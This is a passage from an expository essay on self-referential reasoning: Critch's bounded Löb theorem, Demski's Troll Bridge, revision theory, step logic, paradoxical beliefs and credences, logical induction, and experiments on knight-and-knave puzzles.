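The theorem also allows some forms of limited self-trust. For a single p and a single fixed k, PA₀ always proves B(p, k) → p. If p has a proof within length k, PA₀ proves p. If it doesn't, PA₀ can prove that by going through every proof up to that length. Trusting one's reasoning up to a fixed length is therefore harmless if one has the time to check it. In Critch's theorem, the reasoner instead accepts self-trust as a general principle, for all budgets at once, without checking each case.

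His main example, FairBot, is a limited version of the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. It reads its opponent's code, searches only proofs of at most k symbols, and defects if it finds no proof that the opponent will cooperate. Each program receives 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0.

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself when their proof budget is large enough. Let pₖ be the statement that FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy. By FairBot's rule, B(pₖ, k) → pₖ for every k, so by the theorem pₖ is true for every large enough k. Believing pₖ makes it true, as happened with the belief of Smullyan's reasoner with rheumatism, and both programs benefit. One might instead expect both searches to run out and both programs to defect. When Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians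 and computer scientists, none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

### Troll Bridge

The same kind of argument can also make an agent give up something good. In *Troll Bridge*, the decision theorist Abram Demski describes an agent that wants to get across a river. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, wading across is worth 0, and an explosion on the bridge is worth −10. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

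In a simple version, the agent crosses if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that crossing will earn 10, and otherwise takes the stream. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Let d be the statement "If the agent crosses, the bridge blows up." PA can prove d as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves d.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. By the agent's rule, PA must have proved that crossing will earn 10.
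3. So PA proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up and the agent also earns 10. These cannot both happen, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this by checking the proof that made it cross. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up, which is d. They relied on the supposition that PA proves d, so if PA proves d, then d is true.
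7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves d.

If PA is consistent, the agent now takes the stream. *Troll Bridge* first gives a version of the argument that supposes the agent crosses and applies Löb's theorem within that supposition. A reader pointed out that this is not valid in general. The order of suppositions used above avoids the problem.

Demski objects to this agent's reason for staying off the bridge. The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up, when it should at most be unsure. He does not find the decision itself strange, because the agent acts only on proofs and cannot prove that PA is consistent.

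The agent's caution looks less reasonable if it can take risks. In the probabilistic form of the problem, the agent gives probability 0 to anything it can refute and usually chooses the action with the higher expected value, taking the stream if there is a tie. The exception is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action to which it gives probability 0. This rule stops a consistent agent from proving in advance what it will do. Without it, an agent might reject a good action merely because it had proved that it would not take that action. If the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, the troll blows up the bridge.

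1. Suppose the agent can prove d, the statement that the bridge blows up if it crosses.
2. Suppose also that it crosses. Because it can prove d, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so it did not cross for the expected value. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
4. So if the agent can prove d, then d is true, and by Löb's theorem it can prove d.

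The agent now expects −10 from crossing, so it takes the stream. It would do the same even if the penalty for the explosion were only 0.000001 and it thought its own logic was very likely consistent, because it never weighs the risk. Demski observes that the argument works only because the agent accepts it as a sufficient reason not to cross.

### Whether a limited or uncertain agent escapes

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought that a sensible agent, confident but not certain of its own consistency, would cross, because the expected value is positive and acting on it does not reveal any inconsistency. Demski replied that being uncertain about logic does not protect the agent, because once it finds the proof of d, it becomes certain of d and its earlier confidence no longer matters.

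Another reader objected that a limited agent may never find the proof. The argument assumes that if d is provable, the agent expects crossing to go badly, but an agent that has not yet seen a proof of d may still expect crossing to go well, and so cross for a good reason. Reading "provable" as "provable within the agent's own search" can repair this step, but the original form of Löb's theorem does not cover limited searches. The reader found it odd that the troll should defeat an agent with unlimited logical ability but not a weaker one.

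Demski agreed that "provable" has to mean that the agent can find a proof, and pointed to Critch's theorem as a suitable version of Löb's. He added that it needs further assumptions, because a limited search may not find the right proof.

Eisenstat had already considered an agent that checks every proof up to n symbols. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* responds to a proposal for deciding what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Logic alone cannot settle this, because if the agent never crosses, every statement that begins "If the agent crosses" is true. The proposal was to trust whichever conclusion has the much shorter proof. Eisenstat showed that there is a proof that crossing would go badly whose length grows only like log n, while any proof that crossing would go well must be longer than the agent's whole search.

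An agent that searches for proofs systematically escapes only if its budget is tiny, while one that searches haphazardly may cross for a while but has no lasting protection. Demski describes an agent that learns to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and meets a troll bridge again and again. It may cross many times, earning 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again. Demski does not give the proof for this case. Occasionally crossing at random does not help, because the troll also counts randomness as a bad reason for crossing.

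An agent that doesn't use logic can do better. A typical reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour according to past rewards. If it starts out expecting crossing to go well, it crosses, gets its reward of 10 and keeps crossing. If it starts out with low expectations and crosses only when exploring at random, the troll makes those crossings go badly and its expectations stay low. Whether it fails therefore depends on its initial expectations, whereas the agent that reasons logically becomes certain of disaster whatever it expected at first.

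### Whether the agent is making a mistake

Eisenstat argues that the agent reasons "causally backwards" when it supposes that it crosses the bridge and concludes that its search must have found a certain proof. The inference is logically valid, but the search causes the crossing, and when we ask what would happen if we did something, we normally hold the causes fixed and consider only the effects. Crossing the bridge does not affect whether PA is consistent.

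Demski compares the agent to a chess player considering a surprising move. Suppose she reasons that the move is bad because only a bad player would make it, and a bad player would then bungle the rest of the game. Her reasoning would be circular, because she would be avoiding the move only because it looks insane, and it would look insane only because she avoids it. She should first work out where the move leads.

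Several readers of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent, which crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe. Such a proof would amount to proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can prove that. So if this agent ever crossed, it would be inconsistent, and the troll really would blow up the bridge. Demski accepted this description and conceded that the reasoning is not obviously pathological.

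This defence works well for the agent that acts only on proofs, because an outsider who examined its program would reach the same conclusion about it as the agent does. The defence is much weaker for the probabilistic agent, which does not need a proof of safety and could cross as a calculated risk. This agent has no reason to avoid crossing until it accepts the argument that crossing is bad.

Another objection is that the result depends on details of the agent's program. The original argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it can prove nothing useful. Demski replied that one can change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default.

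Dropping the chicken rule would remove the troll's opportunity, but the agent could then again reject good actions because it had proved that it would not take them. Demski prefers an agent that learns from experience what its actions lead to, and keeps those expectations even when they conflict with what its logic implies. If such an agent had crossed many similar bridges safely, it could cross this one. A reader worried that it would be ignoring what looks like conclusive evidence. Demski thinks a solution requires this, because the troll will fool any agent whose expectations follow everything it can prove.

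### Revising a guess about truth

In all these arguments, a reasoner never retracts what it has proved. Other theories let a reasoner hold a belief at one stage and drop it at the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* describes one such theory, which Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger developed independently of each other and Gupta and Nuel Belnap set out in a 1993 book.

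It begins with a guess about which sentences are true. We use the guess to interpret the word "true", work out the value of each sentence, and take the results as our next guess. Take the liar sentence, the truth-teller and these three sentences:

A. B is true or C is true.
B. A is true.
C. A is not true.

Here is what happens from one possible starting guess.

| Sentence | Starting guess | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 |
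|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar sentence | False | True | False | True |
| Truth-teller | False | False | False | False |
| A | False | True | True | True |
| B | True | False | True | True |
| C | False | True | False | False |

The liar sentence changes its value at every revision. The truth-teller keeps its starting value, so it would have stayed true if we had guessed true. A, B and C settle on the values in the last column within three revisions, whatever the starting guess.

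Ordinary reasoning gives the same values for A, B and C. Either A is true or it is not, so one of B and C is true, and therefore A is true. Kripke's theory usually counts all three as neither true nor false, because they are ungrounded. Revision theory also distinguishes the liar sentence, which never settles, from the truth-teller, which settles on a value that depends on the starting guess.

The theory is meant to describe our unstable reasoning about truth, not to remove the paradox. A reasoner that followed it would alternate between calling the liar sentence true and calling it not true, but would never hold both at once. More time would not help it settle, because it would be back at its starting guess after any even number of revisions and hold the opposite after any odd number. It could, however, notice that an earlier guess had returned and, since each guess determines the next,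 conclude that the alternation will never end.

### Noticing a contradiction in time

In *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) describe step logic, which developed into active logic. At each step, the reasoner draws only finitely many conclusions from what it believed at the step before, and it updates its belief about the current time. *An Approach to Human level Commonsense Reasoning* gives the example of someone with a lunch appointment at noon, who has to stop reading the newspaper and put on a coat early enough to start walking at 11:45. To plan this, a reasoner has to account for the time it spends thinking.

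Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis want to avoid the "swamping problem", in which a reasoner with contradictory beliefs comes to believe everything. Most logicians study everything a reasoner would eventually conclude, but a reasoner that works in steps can catch a contradiction before it spreads. In *On the reasoning of real word agents*, a reasoner that believes both P and ¬P at one step records at the next step that they conflict. It can then stop using either belief until it finds out which is wrong. It does this with the same reasoning it uses for everything else, because deciding between two beliefs about birds, for example, takes other knowledge about birds.

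This rule catches only direct contradictions. Beliefs that conflict less obviously can remain until the reasoner derives some P and its negation from them. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis accept this because they want to describe fallible reasoners. Such a reasoner's beliefs may be inconsistent even though an outsider's theory of what it believes at each step remains consistent.

The reasoner's knowledge of its own beliefs also lags by one step. If it found that p was not among its beliefs and added "I do not believe p" at the same step, it would change the set of beliefs it was describing. It would also have to add infinitely many such statements, one for each thing it does not believe. It can therefore know only that it did not believe p at the previous step.

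The delay stops Buridan's sentence, "You do not believe this sentence," from destabilising the reasoner. The reasoner can note that it did not believe the sentence at the last step and conclude that the sentence was true then. This conclusion does not conflict with its beliefs about the present step.

The islander's remark, "You will never believe that I am a knight", covers every step, so the delay alone does not make it harmless. Suppose the reasoner trusts itself enough to conclude that he is a knight. At the next step it notices that it has held this belief and can infer that he is a knave. It now believes both, so it records the conflict and sets both beliefs aside. But it can still remember having believed him a knight, and if it still accepts the rules of the island, it can conclude from this that he is a knave. This time it has no reason to change its mind.

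## What degree of belief should a reasoner give a sentence about that very belief?

A reasoner whose self-knowledge lags one step behind its beliefs can safely consider Buridan's sentence, "I do not believe this sentence". A reasoner that knows its present beliefs cannot. Suppose Galileo is a reasoner of the second kind and considers the sentence for the first time. He knows that he does not believe it, so he has conclusive evidence that it is true. But if he came to believe it, he would know that he did, and would then have conclusive evidence that it is false.

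Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, base this example on the thirteenth sophism in Buridan's *Sophismata*. Tyler Burge had discussed sentences of this kind in 1978 and 1984. It is hard to say what Galileo ought to believe. He only has to know what his own beliefs are to get into trouble, whereas the reasoner in Thomason's proof has to trust his.

Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, turns the puzzle into a conflict between three principles:

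- Consistency: if you believe a proposition, you should not also believe its negation.
- Evidence: if your evidence makes a proposition certain, you should believe it.
- Possibility: if you have been rational so far, you can always continue to meet the demands of rationality.

Caie imagines an agent, Alpha, that always knows whether it believes the sentence. If Alpha does not believe it, Alpha is ignoring conclusive evidence for it. If Alpha believes it, the evidence makes the negation certain, so Alpha should believe the negation instead. Alpha therefore cannot satisfy both Consistency and Evidence, even though it has done nothing irrational beforehand, and Possibility rules out such a case.

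### Withholding belief

Conee (1987), in *Evident, but rationally unacceptable*, gives up the principle about evidence and holds that evidence can establish a proposition without giving a person sufficient grounds to accept it. Galileo should withhold judgement, although he can see that doing so makes the sentence true. This is the only way he can avoid a mistake. He would be wrong if he believed the sentence, and he would also be wrong if he believed its negation instead, because he would then not believe the sentence.

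In 1994 Conee added that a reason to believe something has to do with gaining knowledge. Galileo cannot come to know the sentence by believing it, so his evidence gives him no reason to believe it.

One alternative is that Galileo should follow his evidence, believing the sentence, giving it up and believing it again without end. Tal and Silva find this less absurd than it sounds. The sentence "It is raining now" also changes its truth value, and nobody thinks it irrational to change one's belief when the weather changes. The comparison is imperfect, because the weather does not change in response to someone's opinion of it, but it shows that the time matters. If the sentence is "Galileo does not believe this sentence at noon", he can believe it at one o'clock and be right.

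Tal and Silva also argue that Conee's approach has a similar problem. Suppose that a truthful demon will make a coin land heads if you believe it will land heads, and tails if you believe it will land tails. Whichever you believe will be true, but your evidence does not yet favour either side. If rational belief requires supporting evidence, you should withhold judgement. In a variant where the proposition is true exactly when you believe it, you can infer from withholding judgement that it is false, so you should immediately disbelieve it. The approach therefore recommends an attitude you know you will have to abandon. Tal and Silva consider revising it so that a belief is rational if your evidence puts you in a position to know it, even if that evidence does not support it in advance. You could then believe either side from the start, while Galileo should still withhold judgement.

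Caie objects that Alpha cannot withhold judgement. He replaces the sentence with ρ, the proposition that Alpha does not believe ρ.

1. Suppose that Alpha does not believe ρ.
2. Alpha knows its own beliefs, so it believes that it does not believe ρ.
3. But that is ρ itself, so Alpha believes ρ, which contradicts step 1.
4. So Alpha believes ρ. It also knows that it believes ρ, and so believes the negation of ρ.

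Alpha has contradictory beliefs, and we reached this result without assuming that it should follow its evidence. One can reply that the contradiction comes from how Alpha is built. If an agent's brain forced it to believe a contradiction, we would not conclude that the demands of rationality conflict. Caie has to show that rationality requires Alpha to notice its own beliefs, not merely that Alpha always notices them.

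### Impossible demands and indeterminate beliefs

Perhaps the requirements of rationality are sometimes impossible to meet. In a well-known problem in decision theory, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and going to Aleppo, and is convinced that Death will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. Once he has chosen, he is certain that the other city would have been safer. Causal decision theory judges actions by what they would bring about, so whichever city he picks, it implies that he should have picked the other.

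Caie thinks that accepting such dilemmas has a serious drawback. When we criticise someone's beliefs, we imply that some other set of beliefs would have been beyond criticism. If the requirements of rationality were impossible for Alpha to meet, we could criticise Alpha whatever it believed, and the criticism would be pointless.

Giving up Consistency is no easier. Evidence for a proposition is evidence against its negation, so a reasoner can never have strong evidence for both. An author may reasonably believe each claim in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake, but she has strong evidence for each of these beliefs.

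Caie's own proposal keeps all three principles and changes the logic. Alpha is still at fault if it believes the sentence, and also if it does not. But to conclude that Alpha is at fault, we also need the premise that it either believes the sentence or does not. Some logicians reject the corresponding premise about the liar sentence, that it is either true or not true. Caie argues that they should also reject the premise about Alpha, because it is indeterminate whether Alpha believes the sentence. He returned to this view in a 2012 article, *Belief and Indeterminacy*.

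Caie argues that when we attribute beliefs to people, we should, other things being equal, prefer the description that makes them most rational. If classical logic is negotiable, the most rational description of Alpha is one on which its belief is indeterminate. Caie uses this principle to explain why a fact about someone's mind could disappear because it would be awkward, which may seem odd. This indeterminacy is easier to accept if having beliefs means being in an overall state that distinguishes some possibilities from others than if each belief is a separate item stored in the mind.

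The proposal also conflicts with the usual advice about the liar sentence, which is to reject both the sentence and its negation. If Alpha rejects "I do not believe this sentence", then Alpha definitely does not believe it, and the original problem returns. The revenge sentence "I do not determinately believe this sentence" raises another problem. If it is indeterminate whether Alpha believes this sentence, then Alpha does not determinately believe it, so the sentence is true. Caie's defender would need further levels of indeterminacy to avoid concluding that Alpha should believe it.

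### Exact self-knowledge and degrees of belief

Belief comes in degrees, so an agent might hope to partly believe such a sentence instead of accepting or rejecting it. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Let c be the sentence "My credence in c is below 0.5", and suppose the agent always knows its credence in c exactly.

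| Credence in c | What the agent is certain of | Credence it should have in c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its credence is below 0.5, so c is true | 1 |
| 0.4 | Its credence is below 0.5, so c is true | 1 |
| 0.5 | Its credence is not below 0.5, so c is false | 0 |
| 1 | Its credence is not below 0.5, so c is false | 0 |

An agent that knows its own credences has no stable credence in the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below 0.5." If its credence is below 0.5, the sentence is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is 0.5 or higher, the sentence is false, so its credence should be 0. An agent that keeps correcting itself therefore alternates between 0 and 1.

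Caie gives a version with a threshold of 0.9 and identifies the two assumptions about credences behind it. First, if one sentence implies another, the agent should be at least as confident of the second as of the first, so equivalent sentences should have the same credence. Second, the credences of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1. Both follow from coherence, the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability.

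The usual defence of coherence is that an incoherent agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in c but is certain that its credence in c is below 0.5. It will sell a $1 bet on c for 40 cents, and it will pay $1 for a bet that pays $1 if its credence in c is below 0.5. The two bets pay out in the same circumstances, so the agent loses 60 cents whatever happens. Caie admits that losing money is a practical failing, but he thinks this loss reveals a mistake in reasoning, because the agent could have worked out how the bets were connected.

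### When accuracy conflicts with coherence

In a 2013 article, *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence*, Caie argued that an agent that wants accurate credences may have to be incoherent. A common way to measure inaccuracy is to count a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0, take the gap between each credence and the truth, and add the squares of the gaps. For c and its negation, some possible results are:

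| Credence in c | Credence in ¬c | Is c true? | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | Yes | 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.52 |
| 0.49 | 0 | Yes | 0.26 + 0 = 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The last row has the lowest inaccuracy of any pair of credences, but its credences add up to 1.5. The lowest inaccuracy a coherent agent can achieve is 0.5, which is twice as high. An agent that cared only about accuracy would therefore be certain that c is false while having credence 0.5 in c.

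One reply is that an agent's credences should fit the facts, and the agent should not choose them for their effect on the facts. In the last row, c is false and the agent knows it, so a credence of 0 would fit the facts better. The agent keeps its credence at 0.5 only because lowering it would make c true. It would also pay 50 cents for a bet on c and $1 for a bet on ¬c, a total of $1.50 for two bets that can return only $1 between them.

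This reply is awkward for anyone who agrees with Conee about Galileo. Galileo's evidence already establishes that the sentence is true, so Conee's reason for withholding judgement is also about what would happen if Galileo adopted a belief. If foreseen effects count in Galileo's case, we need to explain why they should not count here.

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that an agent should suspend judgement about sentences like c. An agent that suspends judgement has an imprecise credence, which we can picture as a range, such as 0.3 to 0.7. This weakens the demand for coherence in a way the agent can justify. But Bowen finds that the solution leads to a revenge problem about suspended judgement itself. "Either my credence in this sentence is below 0.5 or I suspend judgement about it" seems to be an example, because suspending judgement makes it true.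 Bowen responds that the agent can have an indeterminate attitude to revenge sentences, which brings her close to Caie's earlier position.

*How to express self-referential probability: A Kripkean proposal* changes the principle of self-knowledge instead. It replaces the usual opening condition, "If my credence in p is at least 0.5", with "If it is true that my credence in p is at least 0.5". The revised principle requires less of the agent in a theory like Kripke's, where some sentences are neither true nor false. Gorbow made a similar change to the principle that knowledge is true.

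### Believing oneself reliably wrong

An agent can also face an equivalence of this kind because of evidence about its own judgement. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish evidence that a person's faculty is unreliable, meaning it does not track the truth very well, from evidence that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to be wrong. They argue that the two call for very different responses, and prove limits on how far someone can reasonably think herself mistaken.

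If a reasoner has coherent credences and knows which of two options she leans towards, she can never think it more likely than not that she is leaning the wrong way. For example, a driver has credence 0.7 that she should turn left, and knows this. She therefore thinks the probability that she is leaning the wrong way is 0.3. If she hears that she usually leans the wrong way, she may lower her credence in "left" to 0.1, but then she leans towards "right" and thinks the probability of error is only 0.1.

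A reasoner can believe that she leaned toward the wrong answer before she changed her mind. She can also believe that somebody else always leans toward the wrong answer, and do the opposite of what that person suggests. The difficulty arises only if she is told that whichever answer she leans toward now is wrong.

Caie reports that Egan and Elga, like Roy Sorensen, conclude that nobody can rationally believe she is an anti-expert about a proposition, meaning that it is true exactly when she does not believe it. Caie objects that she might have excellent evidence that she is one, perhaps from several trusted informants. He calls the view that she should ignore such evidence "ostrich rationality". She needs no informants for "I do not believe this sentence", because its meaning makes it true exactly when she does not believe it.

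Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that for agents like us, believing oneself an anti-expert can sometimes be more rational than not believing it. People often do not know exactly how confident they are, which loosens the limit. If the driver is only 95% sure which way she leans, she can coherently assign a probability of up to 0.55 to leaning the wrong way, and this maximum rises as she becomes less sure.

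### Knowing one's probabilities almost exactly

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that a reasoner can avoid the contradiction if its self-knowledge is very slightly limited. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) calls this result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The theorem rules out a general truth predicate, but a consistent theory can still contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to sentences, including sentences about P.

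The reasoner's self-knowledge follows this principle, for all fractions a and b:

**If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that P(φ) lies strictly between a and b.**

Since a and b can be as close together as we like, the reasoner knows each of its probabilities to within any margin of error, however small. But it may not know the exact value. The principle determines what probability it gives to c, which is now the sentence "P(c) is below 0.5":

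1. Suppose that P(c) is below 0.5, for example 0.4. The reasoner is certain that P(c) lies between 0.39 and 0.41, so it is certain that c is true. P(c) would then be 1, not 0.4.
2. Suppose that P(c) is above 0.5, for example 0.6. The reasoner is certain that P(c) lies between 0.59 and 0.61, so it is certain that c is false. P(c) would then be 0, not 0.6.
3. So P(c) is exactly 0.5. The reasoner is certain that P(c) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. None of these ranges tells it whether P(c) is below 0.5, so it can remain undecided about c.

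If the principle said "at least a and at most b" instead of "strictly between", we could set both a and b to 0.5. The reasoner would then be certain that P(c) is 0.5 and hence that c is false, and the contradiction would return.

This protection permanently prevents the reasoner from recognising that c is false. P(c) is 0.5, which makes c false, and an outside observer can see this, but the reasoner can never improve on that probability.

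*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains a more practical drawback, which is that the proof uses a fixed-point theorem that shows a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but not how to compute it. The reasoner's self-trust is also limited, because the principle is a fact about the reasoner stated from outside, and the reasoner need not believe it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents a proof that the reasoner cannot give any positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and obeys an internal version of the principle. In this respect the reasoner resembles Smullyan's accurate visitor, who was safe as long as she had no opinion about her own accuracy.

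### Pricing sentences in a market

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day, while a slower process proves theorems one by one. The aim is to recognise which sentences are true long before they are proved.

They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.3 means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling in response to the prices. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited, judged by what the slower process has proved so far. The definition is then:

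**A market is a logical inductor if no trader that a program can run efficiently exploits it.**

"Efficiently" means that the time to compute the strategy for day n is at most some fixed power of n. Traders must also respond to prices continuously, so that a tiny change in a price only slightly changes how much they buy or sell.

Choose a threshold p between 0 and 1, and for each day n let cₙ be the sentence "The price of cₙ on day n is below p". The diagonal lemma supplies these sentences. The theorem on resistance to paradox is:

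**As n grows, the price of cₙ on day n converges to p.**

The main idea is that a trader could profit from any other result. Suppose that p is 0.5.

1. If the price of cₙ on day n is 40 cents, cₙ is true. A trader can buy the share for 40 cents and later receive $1.
2. If the price is 60 cents, cₙ is false. A trader can sell the share for 60 cents and never have to pay anything out.
3. If the prices kept straying from 50 cents by some fixed amount, a trader could repeat one of these trades for ever and exploit the market.
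4. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the prices must eventually stay as close to 50 cents as we like.

This explains where the prices must go, but not why suitable prices exist. Suppose that a trader buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. The trader wants to trade at every price, so no price settles the market. An agent that knows its credence exactly has the same problem. A continuous trader instead buys less and less as the price rises toward 50 cents, and sells less and less as it falls toward 50 cents, so at some price in between the trader does neither.

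The program uses a similar method to find such prices for many sentences at once. The method relies on a rule that raises the price of any share the traders want to buy and lowers the price of any share they want to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders buy only shares that already cost $1 and sell only shares that already cost $0, so they cannot profit. The program searches for a close enough approximation to these prices.

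Each cₙ is either true or false, and after day n anyone with enough computing power can find out which by calculating the price. With a threshold of 0.8, the proportion of true sentences so far keeps returning to about 80%. No efficient method can make money by predicting which side of the threshold the price will fall on.

### What logical inductors know and trust about themselves

Logical inductors can learn about their own probabilities. If those probabilities follow a pattern that a program can describe efficiently, such as staying between 0.6 and 0.7 for a certain series of sentences, the inductors learn to recognise the pattern on the same day. The guarantee excludes only cases very close to the boundaries, and the excluded margin shrinks towards zero.

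Logical inductors also trust their future opinions, though not blindly. Asked how likely a sentence is on the assumption that it will later give that sentence a probability above 95%, a logical inductor learns to answer with at least 95%. But consider the sentence "Tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the reasoner assumes that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 0.5, it answers that the sentence is almost certainly false, but if it assumes only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it answers about 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* therefore states the principle of self-trust for limited-precision information about future probabilities, because with exact information today's reasoner could and should correct tomorrow's.

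A logical inductor can gain confidence in arithmetic despite Gödel's theorem. Suppose that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A logical inductor based on it learns to expect no proof of a contradiction within any length that a program can calculate from the day's number, however fast that length grows. But its probability for the general statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute that statement.

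Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their program is impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees describe what happens eventually, with poor limits on how long this takes. The theorem about cₙ concerns a long series of similar sentences, so it gives no guarantee about a single sentence that the reasoner considers early on. The program also does not make decisions, and resistance to this paradox would not by itself lead an agent to cross the bridge in Demski's troll bridge problem.

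### Whether imprecision is a weakness

Caie regards most limits on human self-knowledge as medical rather than metaphysical, so he allows himself to imagine Alpha. But the limit for credences is mathematical. No number is a coherent credence in c for an agent that knows its credence exactly, so more time, better logic or a more reliable memory would not help. A coherent agent that understands c must be at least slightly unsure of its own credence in it. Caie could reply that the agent should give up coherence, but then it would accept a guaranteed loss.

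A reasoner that knows its own credence only imprecisely is at a disadvantage against someone with better information. A friend with a sufficiently precise brain scanner could see that the reasoner's credence in c was 0.4999 and win a bet against it. The disadvantage is narrow, because the reasoner can know its credence to within any practical margin and is uncertain only about a sentence whose truth depends on a smaller difference. A logical inductor can later find out whether such a sentence was true by calculating what its credence was, but the reasoner in the 2013 construction never can.

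The same protection may be available for full belief. Suppose believing a sentence means having a credence of at least 0.9 in it. "I do not believe this sentence" is then equivalent to "My credence in this sentence is below 0.9". A logical inductor that meets a long series of such sentences will give them probabilities closer and closer to 0.9, and will be unable to tell on a given day whether it believes that day's sentence. From the inductor's perspective, this is much like Caie's indeterminate belief, but it requires no change to classical logic, because the probability is in fact either below 0.9 or not.

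## What do people do with paradoxical sentences?

A logical inductor given a long series of paradoxical sentences adjusts its probabilities until nobody can profit by betting against them. People given one such sentence usually answer quickly, or decide there isn't an answer, and move on. Psychologists have studied which sentences get which response, mostly with puzzles borrowed from Smullyan's island.

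### Knights and knaves in the laboratory

In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips gave people puzzles modelled on Smullyan's. In one puzzle of this kind, an islander says, "Either I am a knave or my friend here is a knight." If the speaker were a knave, the first half of his statement would be true, making the whole statement true, but knaves cannot make true statements. So he is a knight and his statement is true. Since its first half is false, its second half must be true, and his friend is also a knight.

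Elqayam (2005), in *Mental Models, Model-theoretic Semantics, and the Psychosemantic Conception of Truth*, describes the dispute that followed. Rips held that people solve these puzzles by constructing mental proofs from rules of inference, with four extra rules that define knights and knaves. A puzzle should then be harder if its proof is longer or uses less familiar rules. In 1990 Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne replied that people imagine the possible situations instead. Following every supposition to its end would overload memory, so they expected people to look for shortcuts. When they reanalysed Rips's results, they found that puzzles with a shortcut were easier than puzzles that needed the full chain of suppositions. Byrne and Simon Handley later found evidence that people use several strategies.

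### The collapse illusion

On the island, "I am a knave" is the liar sentence. A knight cannot say it, because it would be false, and a knave cannot say it, because it would be true. "I am a knight" is the truth-teller sentence, and either a knight or a knave could say it.

Elqayam asked students to judge sentences like these, including some joined to an ordinary statement. The table compares the correct answers with the ones students usually gave.

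| Sentence | Who could say it | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a knight" | A knight or a knave | A knight |
| "I am a knave" | Nobody | Nobody |
| "I am a knight and snow is white" | A knight or a knave | A knight |
| "I am a knave and snow is white" | Nobody | Nobody |

People tend to judge the liar sentence correctly, but they wrongly treat the truth-teller as true. Elqayam calls this the collapse illusion, because the three possible verdicts ("true", "false" and "neither") collapse into two. She found it in three experiments with different methods and groups of students.

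In a typical result, students gave a definite verdict of true or false on 50% of the combinations that contained the truth-teller, but on only 23% of those that contained the liar sentence. Elqayam also counted how often they gave the same verdict as on a corresponding combination of ordinary statements, which was 74% of the time for the truth-teller and 63% for the liar sentence. These figures are harder to interpret because more verdicts matched than were definite, so some of the matching verdicts must have been "neither". The illusion is only a tendency, since half of the truth-teller combinations did not get a definite verdict.

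Elqayam, Handley and Evans (2005), in *The Limits of Supposing*, explain the illusion by where people stop reasoning. A person first forms a single picture of the speaker from the wording. "I am a knight" suggests a knight, which produces no contradiction, so most people never check whether a knave could say the same thing. "I am a knave" suggests a knave, which leads to a contradiction, so they try a knight, which leads to another. They then give up and answer "neither".

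If this is right, people do better with the liar sentence only because the contradiction forces them to consider both cases. It would also explain why one experiment found that shallow reasoners are more prone to the illusion. Someone who habitually checks a second possibility will notice that a knave could claim to be a knight.

Elqayam considers the illusion strong evidence against theories like Rips's. She argues that the liar sentence and the truth-teller both formally lack a definite truth value, so people who follow formal rules should treat them alike. But someone who applied Rips's rules would derive a contradiction from "I am a knave" and none from "I am a knight", and would show the same illusion if they stopped at the first supposition that worked. The results support the claim that people stop early more than they support either account of how people reason before that.

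### Paradoxes inside an "if"

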